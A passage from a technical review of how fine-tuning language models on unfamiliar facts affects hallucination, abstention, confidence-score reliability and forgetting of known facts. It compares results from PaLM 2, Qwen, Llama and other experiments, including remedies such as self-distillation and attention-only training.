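| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% |

The model trained on MaybeKnown examples did better than the one trained on HighlyKnown examples at both stopping points. At early stopping, both answered over 98% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, but the model trained on MaybeKnown examples got 69.9% of the MaybeKnown test questions right, compared with 60.1% for the other. Training on facts that a model recalls only some of the time seems to help it recall other such facts. A practitioner who filters the data down to HighlyKnown examples would lose this benefit.

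Training on WeaklyKnown examples had an effect somewhat like training on Unknown ones. After 50 epochs, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions had dropped from 95.0% to 73.5%. Accuracy stayed high after training on mixed sets of Known examples, which included WeaklyKnown ones, but there is evidently no sharp line between facts that are safe to train on and facts that are not.

The natural mix, which needs no sorting, did as well as the MaybeKnown set at early stopping. Sorting took more than a million generated answers, 170 for each of 6,142 questions. In this experiment, a practitioner who cares only about accuracy and can find the right stopping point gains little from sorting. Sorting helps more when training runs long or when the practitioner wants the model to abstain.

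### Early stopping creates no abstention

The accuracies so far treat every reply as either right or wrong. Gekhman and colleagues use accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination, which is reasonable for this model. When fine-tuned on the half-Unknown set, it answered 100% of the test questions at both stopping points, so every right answer it lost became a wrong one. The conjecture was partly about a growing willingness to guess, but this part of the experiment can't show such an increase because the model was already answering every question at the earlier stopping point.

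About a third of the test questions were Unknown, and the early-stopped model still answered them, nearly always wrongly. Early stopping had prevented some damage to the model's recall of facts it knew, but it could not have taught the model to decline, since no training example showed a question being declined.

The researchers then kept the same half-Unknown set but replaced the answer to every Unknown example with "I don't know". This time the model declined many of the test questions. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was 61.8% at both stopping points, and its coverage was 58.7% at early stopping and 55.6% after 50 epochs. Multiplying accuracy by coverage gives the outcomes per 100 test questions:

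| Answers to Unknown examples | Stopping point | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Original answers | 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With the original answers, stopping early instead of training for 50 epochs avoids about four wrong answers per 100 questions. At the same early stopping point, changing the target answers avoids about 35 but loses about seven right ones. The model that never abstains is therefore still more accurate over all questions, by 43.0% to 36.3%, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on the use.

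The relabelled model declined selectively, losing seven right answers per 100 questions, when declining 41 at random would have lost about 18. This comparison assumes that the two models would otherwise have answered alike, which nobody tested by making the relabelled model answer the questions it declined. More than a third of the answers it did give were wrong. It also declined at least eight Known questions per 100 asked, since it declined 41% of all questions and only about 33% were Unknown. Some of those eight were probably WeaklyKnown questions, which the model would usually have got wrong.

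Longer training also did less harm once the unfamiliar answers were gone. Accuracy on answered questions was the same at early stopping and after 50 epochs. Out of every 100 questions, the model declined three more after 50 epochs and gave about two fewer right answers, compared with about four fewer when trained on the original answers. Deleting the Unknown examples gives similar protection against overtraining, but it leaves no examples from which the model could learn to decline.

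All of these questions had answers, so the result applies to questions whose answers the model doesn't know, not to unanswerable ones. Half of the relabelled training examples had "I don't know" as their target, and a different share might well have changed the coverage.

### Longer answers and mixed data

The experiment tested only one base model, with answers a few words long. The right stopping point is harder to find in ordinary fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues warn that early stopping may work less well on a mixture of tasks, because each task can have its own best stopping point. Suppose a company trains a model on customer questions and contract summaries, and accuracy on the questions peaks after three epochs while the summaries keep improving until the tenth. By the tenth epoch, the model may have learned many of the unfamiliar facts in the customer answers.

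Developers took up the finding quickly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the models, cites Gekhman and colleagues for the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Meta sampled Llama 3's answers to questions about passages from its pre-training data. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta generated refusals as training data. This method is closer to the relabelling experiment than to early stopping.

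Two years later, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, varied the share of known facts in the training data for long answers. They split the answers in a set of crowd-written conversations into single claims and tested which of these Qwen3-4B's base model could recall consistently. From this they made three training sets, each with the same 1,777 answered prompts and the same 302 refusals. The factual claims that depended on the model's knowledge were all known in one set, half known in another and all unknown in the last. The researchers then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people:

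| Known claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported share of claims | Supported claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models had seen the same number of refusals in training, yet the two that had also learned to write unfamiliar claims hardly ever refused. On a second test, which covered a wider range of subjects, refusals fell less steeply, from 97 to 45 to 22 out of 500. These results suggest that adding some "I don't know" examples may not be enough if the remaining answers still contain facts the model doesn't know. The PaLM 2 experiment could not show this effect because its model had either no refusals to learn from or no unfamiliar answers left in its data.

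The model trained only on known claims also gave the fewest supported facts about people, because it declined so many biographies. Becker and colleagues could not keep the training answers the same length across sets, and the answers averaged 16.5 claims in the all-known set and 12.6 in the all-unknown set. That difference seems unlikely to explain a drop from 214 refusals to 13, but they tested only one base model and one dataset.

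## More epochs and more examples: what happens to confidence scores

The fine-tuned PaLM 2 answered every question unless its training data included "I don't know". A developer who cannot change the training answers can still compute a confidence score for each reply and withhold the low-scoring ones. This helps only if the score still separates good replies from bad ones after fine-tuning. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested whether it does. In one of its examples, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70. A threshold of 0.5 would have blocked the right answer and let the wrong one through.

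The researchers fine-tuned six models, from the small BART Base of 2019 to Qwen 2.5 14B, for each of three tasks: translating English into Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage (the SQuAD dataset) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They computed 12 confidence scores for each model and task, which gives 216 combinations.

### Two kinds of score, and how to grade them

Some of the scores use token probabilities. The simplest is the average log probability of the tokens in a reply. Others use the entropy at each token, or compare the most probable replies the model could have given.

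The other kind of score measures agreement between answers. The researchers sampled three answers to each question, switching off random parts of the network each time, a technique called dropout. If the three answers differ a lot, the model's confidence is presumably low. Three of the 12 scores multiply a measure of probability by a measure of agreement.

To grade a score, the researchers used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). They discard replies one at a time, starting with the least confident, and track the average quality of those that remain. The area under that curve (AUC) is then compared with the areas for discarding at random and for an oracle that always discards the worst reply first:

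$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

For example, a model might give four answers that are, from most to least confident, right, wrong, right and wrong. If the least confident are discarded first, the share that is right with four, three, two and one left is 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 1, which averages 0.67. The oracle would get 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1, which averages 0.79, and discarding at random would average 0.50. The PRR is therefore (0.67 − 0.50)/(0.79 − 0.50), or about 0.57. A perfect ranking gets 1, a ranking no better than chance gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as with translations.

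The researchers call this calibration, but PRR, like AUROC, measures sorting.

### Before and after fine-tuning

PRR got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104. Of these changes, 43 declines and 47 improvements were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning changes confidence scores substantially, in directions nobody can predict from the original model.

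The even split is partly a result of how the changes were counted. Some scores, such as entropy, rise when the model is less sure, and the researchers did not reverse them before calculating PRR. In the example above, reversing the ranking changes 0.57 to −0.57, so when a score of this kind gets better at sorting, it appears to get worse. On BART's translations, the PRR of average token probability rose by 0.209 and that of entropy fell by 0.208. Both changes mean better sorting, but the first counts as an improvement and the second as a decline. The researchers explain the mirrored values in an appendix but do not correct the totals for them.

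The mathematics results have a different problem. Before fine-tuning, each model's PRR on GSM8K has the same magnitude for all 12 scores and does not vary between runs. This would happen if the model got every problem wrong, since there would be nothing to rank and the formula would divide zero by zero. For BART and Flan-T5, all 24 before-and-after changes on GSM8K are between 0.467 and 0.484 in magnitude, which probably reflects an arbitrary starting value rather than anything the models learned.

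Average token probability is easier to interpret because it always goes up with confidence. These are the changes in its PRR on the other two tasks:

| Model | Translation, before to after | Translation, first epoch to final | SQuAD, before to after | SQuAD, first epoch to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART Base | +0.209 | +0.131 | +0.626 | +0.010 |
| Flan-T5 Base | +0.335 | +0.161 | +0.128 | +0.131 |
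| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.092 | +0.111 | +0.081 | −0.115 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.117 | +0.147 | +0.574 | +0.157 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.098 | +0.019 | +0.105 | −0.007 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.155 | +0.023 | +0.126 | −0.005 |

Fine-tuning improved sorting by this score in 11 of the 12 cases. The sizes of the changes are less certain than their direction, because the study's table of PRR values does not always match its table of changes. For BART on SQuAD, the first table shows PRR rising from 0.064 to 0.345, an increase of 0.281, but the second lists the change as 0.626.

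### What longer training and more data changed

Comparisons with the original model are confounded, because a model that has never seen the task may not attempt it properly. The researchers therefore also compared each model after one epoch with the same model at the end of training. PRR fell in 110 of 216 combinations, but only two declines were significant.

So most of the reliable change had happened by the end of the first epoch, while the models were still learning what the task was. Further epochs improved PRR for average token probability in 15 of 18 cases, counting GSM8K, so the study gives little support to the claim that they generally ruin a confidence score. But it doesn't show that extra epochs are harmless, because with three runs per combination and a correction for 216 tests, it could easily miss a moderate decline. Llama's drop of 0.115 on SQuAD would matter to anyone using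 that model.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained for ten epochs and measured PRR after each. It fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. For average token probability, the largest drop in each combination ranged from 0.020 to 0.200. Each of these figures is the worst of nine epoch-to-epoch changes, so part of it is noise, particularly for translation, where the test set had only 253 sentences. Still, anyone who deploys a single saved copy gets whatever PRR that copy has. The confidence score with the highest PRR also changed during training. For Qwen's translations, the ratio between the most probable reply and a less probable one did well in the first epochs, but the summed probability of the top replies later overtook it.

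The researchers then varied the number of training examples between 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. With the number of epochs fixed, PRR differed significantly between sizes in 31 of the 216 combinations. More examples also mean more updates, so they repeated the test with 2,500 updates for every size, and the number fell to 13. Those 13 differences could come from having fewer examples or from repeating them more often, because at the study's usual batch size of eight, 2,500 updates amount to 10 passes through 2,000 examples but 200 passes through 100.

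### Why the scores move

During training, average token probability tends to rise whether or not the replies improve. From one epoch to the next, it rose for 51% to 68% of test replies, depending on the model and task. The researchers call a reply relatively overconfident if its score went up while its quality went down. The clearest case was Llama on SQuAD, where 51% of replies became relatively overconfident between the first epoch and the end of training, while for 12% the score fell and quality rose. In most other combinations of model and task, though, confidence and quality moved together for more than half of replies.

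Scores based on agreement showed the reverse tendency. The researchers measured how much the wording of the three dropout replies varied, and found more replies that had improved while confidence fell. The effect was large mainly in translation by the two smallest models. It is also uncertain, because this score falls when the replies agree more. If the researchers treated a fall as a loss of confidence, some of the apparent underconfidence would really be growing confidence in better replies.

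After another epoch, a model can also become more confident in a bad answer than in a good one, reversing its earlier ranking, even when the quality of the answers has not changed. For BART and Flan-T5 on SQuAD and GSM8K, most of these reversals involved a score that moved in the wrong direction while the quality of that answer stayed the same.

Similarity to the training data may affect confidence scores. BART's token probabilities were somewhat higher on test questions that resembled its training examples, and some agreement scores also shifted with similarity. A question like those in the training data can therefore get a confident answer even if the answer is wrong. However, the relationship was weak, and the researchers tested it only in BART and Flan-T5. For BART on SQuAD, it was no stronger after ten epochs than after one, so it does not explain why additional epochs would do damage.

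### No unanswerable questions in the test

Every question in the study has an answer. The researchers also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but removed the items whose reference answer was that the question could not be answered. On the remaining questions, AUROC for identifying correct answers fell in 35 of 72 cases, though this count has the same problem with reversed scores. The AUROC of average token probability rose for four models and fell for two. Qwen's fell from 0.687 to 0.553, which is close to guessing. A score that ranks right and wrong translations well might still be high for answers to questions about an invented country or to the payphone problem, and these experiments cannot show whether fine-tuning makes that more likely.

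### Choosing when to stop

The researchers ended the main training runs when performance on 100 validation examples had not improved for two epochs. This rule selects for good replies, regardless of how well the confidence scores rank them.

Stopping by validation loss may do somewhat better, since the loss penalises confident mistakes. The two rules can end training at very different points. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on four companies' datasets and found that validation loss started to rise after about two epochs. Beyond that point, judged quality did not improve and the models got worse at following general instructions. Adding examples lowered the loss but did not make a longer run worthwhile.

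Confidence can also keep rising after accuracy has levelled off. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions that they had sorted into known and unknown, following Gekhman and colleagues. When the model was trained on known questions, its test accuracy stopped rising after about 200 updates, but its confidence kept rising until it averaged more than 85% for both right and wrong answers. When it was trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 updates, AUROC was 0.77 for the model trained on known questions and 0.85 for the model trained on unknown ones.

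This complicates the advice from the PaLM 2 experiment. Removing unfamiliar facts protects a model's recall, but training only on familiar facts may leave it overconfident. Removing some of the familiar facts doesn't reliably help. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of the known questions, calibration improved on one dataset and got worse on another.

Validation loss is still only an indirect guide. It measures the probability of the reference answers, while a threshold depends on how the confidence score ranks the model's own replies. A practitioner who plans to withhold answers could save a copy of the model after each epoch and compute PRR or AUROC for each candidate score on held-out questions, including some unanswerable ones. They would then need to choose the copy and the score together.

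### Training that keeps confidence in check

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CogCalib, changes the training loss for familiar examples only:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + I\,\alpha\,L_{\text{cal}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{cal}}$ penalises excessive confidence and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. $I$ is 1 if the model already assigns the target answer a high enough probability and 0 otherwise. The penalty can be label smoothing, which trains the model to assign slightly less than 100% probability to the correct token and spread the remainder over the others.

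With label smoothing as the penalty, calibration error on OpenBookQA fell from 11.2% to 2.5%, and accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.6%. On psychology questions from a different benchmark, calibration error fell from 23.4% to 14.8%, so the penalty helped there too, but much of the overconfidence remained. Applying the penalty to every example, known or not, reduced accuracy.

Results for label smoothing on its own are mixed. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that it can preserve calibration during instruction tuning but is much less effective in some settings, a difference they attribute to the models' hidden and vocabulary sizes. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that label smoothing lowered calibration error for every combination of model and dataset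 tested, with little loss of accuracy.

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried to repair the calibration of a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on human preferences. Label smoothing reduced its calibration error only from 0.195 to 0.190. Five epochs of fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the loss computed only on the answer letter, reduced the error to 0.024 and raised accuracy from 62% to 64%. This was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and adding an explicit calibration term made little difference. When Xiao and colleagues also trained the model to predict the text of the questions, accuracy reached 83%, but calibration error was 0.090 even with the calibration term. They argue that above a certain level of accuracy, a model can't be perfectly calibrated.

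Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, explain why plain supervised fine-tuning can help calibration. If 70% of similar training examples have the answer "yes", the loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 70%. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) reports a calibration error of just 0.0056 for an 8-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning on a task of this sort, predicting what users will like. The argument weakens once a model has seen the same examples many times, because it can then memorise each answer and push that answer's probability towards 100%.

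Xie and colleagues are also among the few to report sorting as well as calibration. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on seven tasks, and average AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879 while calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034. For mathematics and trivia, they used the model's own correct answers as targets. Training on GSM8K's original answers lowered accuracy on that task from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own answers raised it to 94.6%. The training data also included examples in which the model judged whether an answer was correct. For the mathematics and trivia tasks, the confidence score was the probability that the model would judge "yes". Part of the gain in sorting and calibration may therefore come from practice at judging answers, which an ordinary fine-tuning set does not provide.

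## Why learning new facts damages old ones, and two ways to prevent it

As PaLM 2 learned unfamiliar facts, it lost facts it had already known, and accuracy scores could not show why. Kaplan and colleagues, including the lead researcher on the PaLM 2 experiment, recreated it with open models, using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. They then froze parts of the network, changed the training loss and tracked the models' activations. They use "hallucination" only to mean losing a known answer.

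### The same decline in newer models

The researchers sorted questions with SliCK and kept only the two extremes, training on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. These facts were of four types, such as which country a place is in. They tested on held-out HighlyKnown facts of the same types. The figures below are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model unless otherwise noted.

In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format, and its held-out accuracy peaked at 93%. Held-out accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts, and stopped falling once it had learned nearly all of them. Without new facts in the training data, held-out accuracy stayed level and ended at 95.8%. The two larger models ended at 85% to 86% with new facts in the data and 95% to 97% without them.

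Accuracy fell more on MaybeKnown questions, which test facts the model recalled only some of the time, dropping from about 64% to 43%. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions started at around 15% and barely changed when the data included new facts, but dropped to 4% or 5% when the model trained on HighlyKnown facts alone. The PaLM 2 experiment had already suggested that the best-known facts are not the best training data.

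### Updating only the attention layers

Each layer of these models has two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, for instance from the name "Milan" to the position where the answer begins. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, and earlier research suggests that it holds many of the model's stored facts. Kaplan and colleagues froze one part and trained the other:

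| Parameters updated | New facts learned | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Attention-only training taught the model the task and preserved its old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. That suits a practitioner who wants a certain format or tone and doesn't need the facts in the data. Training a subset of the feed-forward matrices gave results in between. With one subset, the model learned 24% of the new facts and kept held-out accuracy at 88%. Forgetting therefore seems to depend mainly on how much new material the model learns, regardless of which parameters are trained.

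Attention-only training has much the same effect as early stopping, since a model stopped at its peak has also learned the format and few new facts, but it doesn't require finding the peak. It is less clear whether attention-only training works in larger models. In their appendix on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Kaplan and colleagues write that training all the attention parameters is not enough, and that old facts are protected only when training is limited to a single attention matrix. The detailed results they cite contradict this, because training all the attention parameters works as well as training any single matrix.

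### Self-distillation

For cases where the model should learn the new facts, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. Distillation trains one model to match another's output probabilities, and here the other model is an earlier copy of the same one. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts alone, so that it learned the question format. They froze a copy of it, the teacher, and went on training the original, the student, on known and new facts together with the loss

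$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}.$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the training answers. $L_{\text{distill}}$ is a KL penalty, averaged over the tokens in the training batch:

$$L_{\text{distill}} = \tau^2\, \text{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The penalty is zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities match for every possible token, and it grows as they diverge. The temperature $\tau$ flattens or sharpens both sets of probabilities before the comparison. The researchers used $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

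On a new fact, the two terms favour different probabilities. Suppose the teacher is asked which country an unfamiliar town is in and gives Spain 60%, Italy 30% and Greece 10%, while the training answer is Greece. The ordinary loss alone would push Greece towards 100%. With $\lambda = 1$ and the temperature ignored, the combined loss is lowest halfway between the teacher's probabilities and the training answer, at Greece 55%, Spain 30% and Italy 15%. Greece is now the top answer, so the model has learned the fact, but Spain and Italy each keep half their old probability. A model trained this way might therefore be less confident about its new facts than about its old ones. Kaplan and colleagues report accuracy but not calibration, so the effect on confidence scores is unknown.

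After 50 epochs the student had learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary training. Its held-out accuracy was 90.8%, about two points below the peak. In the larger models held-out accuracy settled at about 95%. The original model, which had not yet learned the question format, made a poor teacher, and so did copies saved after several epochs of ordinary training. A heavier penalty protected more old facts but slowed the learning of new ones.

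*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a different method, which is meant to teach a new skill. The teacher is the model itself with a worked demonstration in its prompt.

### Why limiting the weights did not work

Self-distillation restricts the model's outputs. Kaplan and colleagues also tried four methods that restrict its parameters, each at its best setting:

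| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (pulls parameters towards zero) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from an earlier copy's parameters | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to each parameter in proportion to its estimated importance for old knowledge. The estimate normally requires the old training data, which is unavailable for a pre-trained model, so the researchers used a sample of known facts instead. A stronger penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44% of the new facts.

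LoRA recovered about five of the 15 lost points. That is less than one might expect from Brahman and colleagues' abstention training, where LoRA eased both forgetting and over-refusal. But the comparison covered only two LoRA sizes and one learning rate. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that low learning rates reduce forgetting but need many more training steps. They also nearly eliminated forgetting with a KL penalty computed on text the model had generated, which supports the case for constraining outputs.

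### A test on ordinary instructions

Real fine-tuning data rarely consists of bare facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and answers, and after each epoch tested it on 229 facts it had known before training:

| Known facts recalled after epoch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 86.9% | 80.3% | 79.5% |
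| Self-distillation | 82.1% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention only | 81.7% | 85.6% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 86.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lost 7.4 points after its peak, while the other two methods finished at or near their best. The final gap was small in absolute terms, with self-distillation ahead of ordinary fine-tuning by about 13 questions out of 229.

The researchers also had a language model judge answers to 200 instructions against reference answers. Ordinary fine-tuning scored best on this measure at the fourth epoch, when the model's recall of known facts had already dropped by more than six points, so early stopping based on answer quality would not have prevented that loss. At that epoch, the judge preferred the model's answers 50.5% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training. The untrained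 model's score varied from 37.8% to 39.8% across repeated runs, so the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation is too small to show which is better.

### Three explanations for the loss

Kaplan and colleagues considered three reasons why new facts might damage old ones. The first is Schulman's explanation that training on unfamiliar answers teaches the model to answer without having the fact. The second is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts push out old ones. The third is interference, in which a new fact disturbs stored facts about similar things.

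To tell the possible causes apart, the researchers taught the model which country each invented place was in. Some places had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the damage came from practice at answering unfamiliar questions, or from the number of facts, both kinds of names should do about equal harm.

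The model learned every new fact in both conditions, but its accuracy on real places fell 39 points when the new facts used a million realistic place names and about four points when they used a million codes. Names with one or two pieces replaced by code fragments did intermediate harm. With 10,000 new facts, the losses were 10.3 points for full names, 7.2 and 3.8 for the two mixtures, and 2.1 for codes. Losses were larger for the kinds of names that the untrained model represented more like real cities.

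A simple model of memory shows why similarity would matter. Let $k_x$ be the internal representation of a subject $x$, and $u_y$ the output direction that stands for an answer $y$. One training step on a new subject $n$ with answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by roughly

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\big(u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar{u})\big)\,\big(k_n \cdot k_h\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how alike the model represents the two places. The model forgets the fact about Milan once Greece overtakes Italy. Facts with only a small lead over their rivals should go first, which fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown questions.

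The formula predicts the order of the four conditions better than the size of the differences between them. The random codes had a similarity of 0.45 to real cities, compared with 0.71 for the name-like places, but they caused at most a fifth as much damage. This may be because small changes leave most of the original answers as the model's top choice.

Self-distillation seems to work by blocking this interference. The model's internal representations of real places drifted by about 11% after ordinary training on places with name-like labels. They drifted by about 5% when the labels were codes, or when the model learned the name-like labels with self-distillation. Penalizing changes to only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens protected old facts about as well as the full penalty, while a penalty on 76 random tokens gave no protection, so the tokens that matter are evidently the plausible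 rival answers.

This is good evidence that interference causes most of the lost facts in this setting. Capacity can still matter elsewhere, since Marek and colleagues found that models close to saturation could not learn new information without overwriting old information. The case against Schulman's explanation is weaker than it looks, because a habit of guessing might also be specific to things that look like place names. The habit would show most clearly on questions the model cannot answer, but the model knew the answers to all the held-out questions well.

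### Hidden facts and erased facts

A model that stops giving an answer may still store it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, on documents about invented people and tracked facts it could already recall. Recall of those facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones, then recovered as it learned them, even though the old facts never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Recall then slowly declined again.

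The researchers' explanation is that early training moves the representations of all the old facts in one shared direction, towards the new answers. This hides the old facts without erasing them, and the shift reverses once the model has learned the new facts individually. Smaller changes to each fact build up more slowly and do lasting damage. When the researchers removed a single direction from the update to each weight matrix, the model recovered most of the old facts but got somewhat worse at recalling the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

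When the new facts concerned real products and their makers, recall of the old facts kept falling instead of recovering, even after the model had learned every new fact. Removing the one direction still restored most of the lost recall. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shared shift stays useful to the model because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of maker.

Stopping early was safest in Kaplan's mixed data, but in a run on new facts alone it could leave the model near its lowest point. The two groups also disagree about whether the choice of answers matters. In Palit's small controlled models, the collapse depended on the new answers being concentrated among a limited set of words. Kaplan and colleagues found almost no difference when they replaced the country names with invented names or codes, but they measured the damage after a million new facts, when lasting changes may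 have outweighed any temporary shift.

### When a whole type of fact is new

Dang, Hu and colleagues studied how new facts are distributed across a dataset in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university, and further pre-trained the small Qwen 2.5 model on biographies of 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of these 2,000 people and tested it on the other half. In four further runs, they replaced all the training facts of one type, such as every university, with facts about the 1,000 people the model had never seen.

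Accuracy on the replaced type fell by more than half; for universities, it dropped from 44.2% to 17.9%. The drop was much smaller when the data kept some known facts of the same type, but a type with no known facts did badly even when it made up little of the data. A mostly familiar dataset can therefore still do harm if, for example, all its facts about drug dosages are new to the model.

Dang and colleagues repeated the test with different training lengths. The losses below are relative to a model trained for the same time on known facts only, and the figures for three epochs are averages calculated from the accuracies they report:

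| Epochs | Loss on the replaced type | Loss on the other types | Loss on real facts from Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 3% | 7% |
| 3 | 54% | 3% | 18% |
| 5 | 53% | 2% | 14% |
| 20 | 49% | 8% | 8% |

Keeping training short evidently gives little protection here. One epoch damaged the replaced type as much as 20 did, even though the model had learned only about half of the new facts after three epochs. Two larger models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, lost 81% and 74% after one epoch.

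That seems to contradict the PaLM 2 experiment, where a model trained entirely on Unknown facts and stopped early still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions. But PaLM 2 could already answer those questions before fine-tuning, whereas Dang's model had only read about its test people in biographies. Even after fine-tuning on known facts, Dang's model answered just 44% to 65% of the questions about them. Part of the "loss" may therefore be a failure to learn how to retrieve facts of that type, which known examples would have taught. This can't explain all of the loss, because it was still 37% after three epochs with real Wikidata facts of four types. The safest conclusion is that early stopping helps when developers choose the stopping point by testing known facts of each type, and that a low number of epochs doesn't guarantee that the model keeps old facts.

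The researchers trace the damage to a shift in attention: after training on new facts, the model attended less to the person's name in the question and more to the surrounding words. Errors also spread to questions with similar wording. When they trained one reasoning task on unknown facts, accuracy fell by 17% to 19% on reworded versions that shared most of its words and by 6% to 7% on versions that shared fewer, whether or not the meaning was the same.

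Their remedy, KnownPatch, saves a small batch of known facts for the end of training. In the hardest test, where all the earlier training data was new, using known facts for the last 20% of the data brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Even 5% at the end worked much better than mixing the same examples in throughout. The patch also helped with types of fact it did not include, which the model could not have relearned from it. This suggests that the patch restores access to old facts, in line with Palit's account. A practitioner who also wants to keep the new facts would need to check that they are not lost in the last stage.

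The evidence for the attention explanation is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, but its attention patterns hardly changed. The same collapse occurred in a tiny network with no attention, so they attribute it to damage to the memories in the feed-forward layers. Kaplan's experiment supports this account, because training only the feed-forward layers reproduced the full loss. Weaker attention to names may accompany the damage without being its main cause.

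### Lost facts and the willingness to guess

Kaplan and Dang measured how many facts a model lost, but not its willingness to abstain. Their training data contained no abstentions, and they tested the model on things it was supposed to know. A model that keeps 90.8% of its old facts through self-distillation may answer the payphone problem as readily as one that keeps 78%.

Zucchet and colleagues tested guessing more directly, because they also asked about people who were not in the model's training data. Without information about a person, the best a model can do is assign each university or birthplace a probability that matches how common it is. Their model instead predicted wrong answers confidently. This overconfidence appeared during pre-training, as soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, so fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts cannot be its only source. The model was still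 less confident about unfamiliar people than about those in its training data, so its probabilities gave some indication of when it lacked the answer.

Becker and colleagues did count refusals. After training on answers with many unfamiliar claims, their models hardly ever declined to write a biography, even though every training set contained the same number of refusals.

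## Chat models that stop admitting ignorance after learning new facts

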